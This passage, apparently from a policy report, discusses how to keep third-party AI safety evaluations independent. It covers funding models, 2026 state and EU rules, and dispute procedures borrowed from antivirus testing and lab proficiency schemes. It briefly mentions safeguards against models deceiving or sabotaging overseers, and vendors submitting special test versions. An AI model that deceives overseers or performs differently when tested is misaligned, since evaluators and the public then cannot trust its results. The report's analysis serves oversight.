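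A voluntary trust is a variation on the second option. Meta set one up, with an initial $130 million over six years, for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, and separate trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends. But the board will eventually need more money, and Meta is its only funder.

For compulsory safety checks, a levy with independent assignment seems the best of the six options. The companies that profit from the technology pay, but no evaluator's income depends on pleasing a particular company. Donors and governments can still pay for tests that the levy fund's managers overlook.

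### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues work out such a scheme in some detail. One body would decide which organizations qualify as evaluators and review the quality of their work. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory, sliding-scale fees from companies in advance, then select and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help run it.

Qualified evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would compare prices only after checking each plan's technical quality and the bidder's expertise and security. Committee members would serve fixed terms and step aside when they had a conflict of interest. If several bidders qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

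The fund would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The reserve is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements, although Kalkar and colleagues would release it only when evidence or risk justified doing so. Setting aside part of the reserve for random checks would be better, because an evaluator would then have to take care over every report.

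The precedents for the fund show that a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight, but not that a central fund can assign evaluators well. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies and is funded by compulsory fees. Those fees pay for the supervision, but the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Similarly, drug companies' fees pay for the US regulator to review clinical trials, most of which the companies design and run themselves.

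If developers keep the right to choose their evaluators, the rules for financial auditors offer a more modest model. Charnock and colleagues cite three of these rules. Auditors must rotate, and some must wait before taking a job with a company they audited. Audit firms must also disclose in writing, before accepting the work and every year afterwards, any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence.

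American rules require the senior people on an audit to rotate, but the firm can keep the same client for decades. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported making companies change audit firms too, but Congress did not adopt this in its 2002 reform. In AI, rotation would take more work, because a new evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's colleagues who don't work inside the developer's company could review the findings instead.

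These rules are worth having, but Gujarat's old system suggests they are not enough on their own. It had certification, compulsory rotation of firms and the threat of being struck off, yet 29% of its readings were falsely reported as within the limit.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, developers generally choose their own evaluators even where the law or an official code requires one:

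| Law or code | Is an outside evaluation compulsory? | Who selects the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, for signatories' riskiest models, with two exceptions | Developer |
| California SB 53 | No | Developer, if it wants one |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | No | Developer, if it wants one |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of compliance from January 2028, but no outside test of each model | Developer |
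| California SB 813 | No | The state approves evaluators, and developers can choose to use one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state approves up to five evaluators for a voluntary pilot |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the testing can be internal. A stricter duty comes from the code of practice, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers that don't sign the code must show compliance another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models began in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

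Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders assess their models, with two exceptions summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer doesn't need an outsider if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The first exception gives the developer considerable discretion. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets the developer compare the new model with one of its own earlier models. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of relevant abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer runs these benchmarks and makes these judgments itself, so its own tests help decide whether anyone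 else has to test the model. However, a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, the kind for which outside testing matters most, shouldn't qualify.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and no outside control over its conclusions. That would exclude a small firm whose one large client is the developer, but probably not a large firm that hopes for a second contract.

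California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though they could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

In July 2026, Illinois added an audit requirement that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's payment can't depend on the results. The developer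 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and gives it access to unredacted documents. But the developer hires an auditor each year and can replace one it considers too strict. The Act has none of the four parts of the Gujarat package, although its ban on payment by results addresses part of the same problem. Its fines are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

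Several other laws and bills would license evaluators. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets organizations apply for official status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. In Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer lenient evaluators, so the state will have to watch the evaluators closely. Virginia has only commissioned a study, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

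Two federal proposals would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a body licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provides for assessments twice a year, but would override some state AI laws. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but the rating agencies of 2008 had official recognition too. Developers could still shop among licensed evaluators unless someone else makes the choice.

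### When a developer interprets its own rules

An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed a safety framework it wrote itself. A dispute in February 2026 showed how much can depend on who interprets such a framework.

That month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity ability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that at this level the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging its overseers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

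OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts to judge that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

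The Midas Project had campaigned against OpenAI for some time, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it the year before, so it was not a neutral observer. OpenAI's reading may also match the framework's original intent, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do serious damage. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant after a model had triggered it, and ran the tests that showed the exception applied. At each step, OpenAI stood to benefit from an answer that let it release the model without the extra safeguards.

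An outside auditor would have helped only if it was free to reject OpenAI's reading, and an auditor hoping to be rehired would have had a reason to accept it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If auditors read safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write them clearly, and auditors would not have to guess what the company had intended. However, developers might respond by promising less.

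Evaluators can also write rules that favor themselves. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has worked on standards for firms that check medical AI products. In 2025, it faced questions because a company had helped write the standards for certifying firms like itself. The company may have known better than most what a competent check involves, but it also had a reason to favor requirements that it already met and that a new competitor would find expensive.

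Kalkar and colleagues would let companies and would-be evaluators give technical advice on what a contract should require, but not vote on who wins the contract. The same split between advising and voting would work for certification standards, especially if the body that writes them publishes the advice it receives and the names of those who gave it.

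## What procedure could settle a disputed result?

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still make mistakes, so the developer's objection may be right even when it has billions at stake. Such disputes are easiest to settle if the two sides agree on the test before anyone knows the score and a third party keeps the questions and repeats part of the work. AI evaluators have tried parts of this procedure. The fullest precedent is antivirus testing, which has had written rules for testers and companies since 2018.

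### Six steps

| Step | Disputes it addresses | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The evaluator publishes the protocol before testing | Claims that it picked the questions or the measure to get a certain result | The developer tunes its product to the test, or the evaluator writes a plan vague enough to allow anything |
| 2. The evaluator shows the developer the configuration and lets it correct errors | Wrong version, settings or access | The developer stalls, or supplies a better version than customers get |
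| 3. The evaluator prints the developer's reply beside the result, but the developer has no veto | Unrealistic use, or the meaning of the score | The developer fills its reply with figures nobody can check |
| 4. A trusted holder keeps the questions, answers and grades | Contamination and withheld data | The holder leaks them to one side, or the evaluator uses secrecy to hide bad questions |
| 5. A third party re-runs a random sample | Faulty grading and mistakes in running the test | Someone steers the sample towards the cases that went well |
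| 6. The evaluator publishes the outcome, whichever side it favors | Quiet withdrawals and uncorrected errors | One side advertises only the part it likes |

Deadlines and limits prevent some abuse. A developer might get a week to check the configuration and one page to reply, with evidence for every figure. The evaluator can publish how it will choose questions without publishing the questions. It can also publish a hash of the question file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator can then prove later that it did not swap questions after seeing the answers. The third party should draw its sample only after the evaluator has handed over all its results.

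Step 2 takes little effort and would have prevented some of the best-known disputes. LexisNexis, for example, could have told the Stanford researchers about its new version before they published. No procedure can settle a disagreement about values, however. ProPublica and Northpointe accepted the same data on COMPAS, but they would still have disagreed about which errors matter most.

### The rules for antivirus tests

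Testing antivirus products raises some of the same problems as testing chatbots. The products change constantly and often depend on servers the vendor controls, and a vendor can treat a tester differently from a customer. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include many vendors and a few testing companies, adopted a standard to deal with the resulting disputes.

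AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a tester to notify vendors at least five business days before starting any test that may include their products. The tester's plan must explain the test's purpose, method and scoring, and how the tester will collect malware samples. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester doesn't have to agree.

A vendor can then become a "participant" at no extra charge. It must disclose its conflicts of interest, any feature that prevents accurate testing, and any material difference between the product it submits and the one customers get. AMTSO's term for a version prepared specially for testing is a "golden sample". (Meta's chatty version of Llama 4 Maverick was similar.) In return, the vendor can check how the tester configured its product and publish a comment on the results on AMTSO's website. The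 tester may respond once to each comment. Vendors that don't participate have a right to comment only on why they stayed out.

If a tester sees a bizarre result, such as a detection rate that drops from 90% to 0% in a month, it must try to contact the vendor before calling the product defective. Under a rule like this, the Chicago researchers would have had to contact GPTZero when its detector seemed to miss all the AI text at one setting.

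The standard lets a tester offer previews and a chance to dispute results only to clients who pay for consultancy, which is a serious weakness. If only some vendors had that chance, the tester must say so clearly beside the scores. That helps readers, but it doesn't help a small vendor correct a wrong score. AMTSO also certifies only that a test followed the process, not that its results are accurate.

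The standard is still in use. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records a test of eight vendors' products by the testing company MRG Effitas, which gave notice on 20 May and started on 26 May. The 2019 text required more notice, so the newer version that applied to this test may have changed the rule. MRG Effitas published the results on 24 August, and vendors could comment until 1 September. Only Avast and Avira, which belong to the same company, became participants. MRG Effitas tested the products of Microsoft and the other five vendors anyway, which shows that a right of reply can work without giving vendors a veto.

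### NSS Labs, CrowdStrike and AMTSO in court

Vendors and testers have also fought in court over who can set the terms of a test. In April 2016, the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs, a testing company, to test its Falcon product privately, but was unhappy with the quality of the work. NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through another company for a public test, although CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited competitive analysis. CrowdStrike told SecurityWeek that any results were "incomplete and materially flawed", but also that it had suspended access once it discovered the account, which would have contributed to any gaps in the results.

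CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its report at a large industry conference. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication. The judge reasoned that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut any inaccurate result and that the public would benefit from the exchange. He also accepted that NSS Labs could not stay in business if any company that questioned its methods could stop a report. The report ranked CrowdStrike's Falcon 12th out of 13 products and rated it "caution", according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

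NSS Labs retracted the result in May 2019 and apologized. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS Labs said its testing had been incomplete and Falcon's prevention features had not been properly enabled. The retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to the evidence. The judge still seems to have been right to allow publication, even though CrowdStrike seems to have been right about the test. The two companies argued for 27 months, but they could have found such a fault in hours by checking the configuration together beforehand.

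In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under antitrust law. It claimed that advance notice let vendors tailor their products to a test, and that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's standard. CrowdStrike left the case as part of the 2019 settlement, according to SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*.

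AMTSO argued that it deserved the partial protection from antitrust claims that American law gives standards bodies. In the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice urged the court not to assume this, because standards bodies must balance different interests and AMTSO admitted that it had more vendors than testers as members. Of the 15 people AMTSO lists in the working group for its 2019 text, ten worked for vendors and two for testing laboratories.

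In August 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims but allowed NSS Labs to amend them (*Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*). The judge pointed out that the standard was voluntary, that ESET had voted against it, and that NSS Labs had not shown how much of the market the vendors controlled. NSS Labs filed a new complaint in October and dropped it on 3 December, the day before its answer to the vendors' latest motions was due, according to Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini. NSS Labs (2019) explained that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced". No court decided whether there had been a boycott, and NSS Labs closed in 2020.

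NSS Labs had a commercial interest in testing on its own terms, but its worry about advance notice was reasonable. An AI developer that knew the type of question in advance could tune its product a lot in a week. A standards body for AI tests would therefore need rules that stop developers from outvoting evaluators and the customers, such as hospitals and schools, who rely on the results.

### Adversarial collaboration

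AMTSO's rules leave the tester in charge of the test's design. In an adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would change their minds.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez worked together to resolve a conflict between their findings. Latham had found that people worked as hard towards assigned goals as towards goals they had helped to set, while Erez had found that they worked less hard towards assigned goals. With their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, they listed the differences between their methods and ran four joint experiments to find out which differences affected the results.

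They reported in 1988 that their results had differed mainly because of how the experimenters assigned the goals. Latham's had given people a reason for the goal, while Erez's had told them curtly what it was. Assigned goals worked about as well as shared ones when they came with a reason. Both researchers' data were sound, but each had drawn too general a conclusion from one way of giving instructions. The disagreement between the two medical chatbot studies could have a similar explanation.

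A participant can still spoil such a study by insisting on a design too weak to prove them wrong, or by finding an excuse afterwards. Written predictions make excuses harder, and a mediator with a casting vote can prevent a deadlock. Companies may be more tempted than professors to avoid a clear result, since a concession could end up in a rival's advertisements or a lawsuit.

### Sending every laboratory the same sample

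Chemists have a routine way to find out whether laboratories disagree because of their methods. An organizer divides one batch of water containing a little lead into identical bottles and sends one to each laboratory. It then works out a score for each laboratory:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's measurement, X is the reference value, and σ is the spread the organizer expects among competent laboratories. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a z of 3 or above, or −3 or below, means something is wrong. If the reference value is 10 micrograms per liter and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 12 has a z of 4.

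An organizer could compare AI evaluators by giving them all the same model and asking them to test the same claim. Stenstrom and colleagues found that hosted copies of a model can differ, so each evaluator would need an identical stored copy. Any large differences in their results would then come from their prompts, tools and grading. The organizer could isolate the grading by sending the same stored answers to several AI judges.

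The reference value should come from experts, because AI judges can share a bias. Suppose experts accept 70% of 500 answers, nine judges accept between 78% and 80%, and a tenth accepts 70%. Compared with the judges' average, the tenth looks faulty, although it may be the only accurate one. The organizer should also compare individual grades, since a judge can reach 70% by accepting the wrong answers. Participants could cheat by taking extra care over samples they know are checks, so the organizer should disguise some samples as ordinary work.

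### Re-running 2% of evaluations

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes routine checks on organizations that evaluate AI systems, including their own. Each organization would submit its scores along with the settings and the random seeds (numbers that let others reproduce a program's random choices). An independent evaluator would review every submission, and 2% would also be independently re-run.

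The re-runs would cover every submitting organization at least once per cycle, with the rest concentrated on systems that scored close to a safety limit. If a re-run's result fell outside the reported margin of error, the organizers would flag it. Any disagreement between the submitter, the reviewer and the re-runner would go to a governing body, which would decide based on the recorded evidence and log the outcome.

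The 2% figure needs revision because a sample that size can include every organization only if they submit an average of at least 50 evaluations each per cycle. If 20 organizations submitted ten each, a 2% sample would be four re-runs, leaving at least 16 organizations unchecked. The Gujarat experiment repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements.

The margin of error is also too wide. For a score of 80% on 200 questions, it is about 5.5 points either way, so a score inflated by four points would probably pass. That margin mostly reflects chance in which questions the evaluator picked, but a re-run uses the same questions. Two runs done honestly should therefore agree much more closely, and the governing body could set a stricter limit.

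Nobody appears to have put the proposal into practice. Raza and colleagues report no trial of the re-runs and describe testing the framework in real settings as "an essential next step". They acknowledge that checking a sample reduces the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but does not remove it. They do not say who would sit on the governing body. They work at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research center with corporate sponsors, so if the institute ran the scheme, it would have to keep those sponsors out of the decisions.

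### A joint study of the medical chatbots

OpenEvidence and the NYU Langone researchers could combine several of these methods to compare OpenEvidence with one general-purpose model. A medical society or foundation with no ties to either side could hold the money, the questions and the results. OpenEvidence and the other model's developer would each pay half the cost in advance, and neither could withdraw after the study began.

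The holder would record the exact version of each product before collecting any questions. OpenEvidence can see what its users ask, so this order would stop it from tuning the product to the test. The holder would draw questions at random, half from OpenEvidence's platform and half from the hospital's version of GPT, and remove details that could identify patients. Both products would answer through the same kind of API, and the holder would compare a few answers with those on the public websites to check that doctors get the same product.

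The holder would also recruit the raters from a national register of physicians and exclude anyone with a financial tie to either company. Each rater would see two unlabeled answers to a question in their own specialty and say which was more accurate. Clarity and citation quality would be secondary measures, so that neither company could complain that the study ignored its product's strength. A separate panel would look for dangerous mistakes, because an answer that most doctors prefer can still be unsafe.

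Before the first rating, both sides would sign a statement of what they would conclude from each possible result. For example, if each product won on questions from its own side's platform, they would conclude that neither is better for all clinical questions.

How many ratings would this take? Suppose that doctors really prefer one product 55% to 45% and that the study should have an 80% chance of detecting this. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of comparisons needed is

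n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. A 60 to 40 preference would need only about 195 comparisons, since a larger difference is easier to detect.

The 780 comparisons have to be decisive and independent. If doctors call 30% of the pairs a tie, the study needs about 1,110 comparisons to get 780 decisive ones. Ratings from the same doctor tend to resemble each other. If each doctor rates ten pairs and the correlation between their ratings is 0.05, the study needs 1.45 times as many comparisons (1 + 9 × 0.05), or about 1,600 by 160 doctors. Getting a separate answer for each platform's questions, which is what the two sides disagree about, would take about 3,200 comparisons by 320 doctors.

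### Cost, and models that change

If each comparison took ten minutes and doctors earned $150 an hour, 3,200 comparisons would cost about $80,000. Recruitment, privacy checks and analysis could cost more than the ratings. In the study by Feng and colleagues, only 1.2% of the invited physicians completed the evaluation, and at that rate the holder would have to invite about 27,000. A company valued at $12 billion could afford the total, but many university teams could not. A study this large would also be excessive for most disputes, so the two sides should start with a configuration check, which may take only a few hours.

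A more serious objection is that the models will have changed before the study is finished. The Delaware judge in the CrowdStrike case observed that the public would not care how well old products worked once new ones were on the market. An AI developer can replace a model within months, and a developer that expects to lose has a reason to prolong negotiations.

Collecting the ratings need not take long, however. Feng and colleagues posted their results less than two weeks after OpenEvidence first approached them. Agreeing on the design would probably take much longer, but the two sides would need to do it only once. The holder could then repeat the study with new questions whenever a major version came out, much as antivirus laboratories test new versions every few months. Each developer would have to keep the tested version available to the holder for a year, so that someone could re-run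 the test if its result was disputed. If a developer said its latest version had fixed a problem, it could enter that version in the next round.
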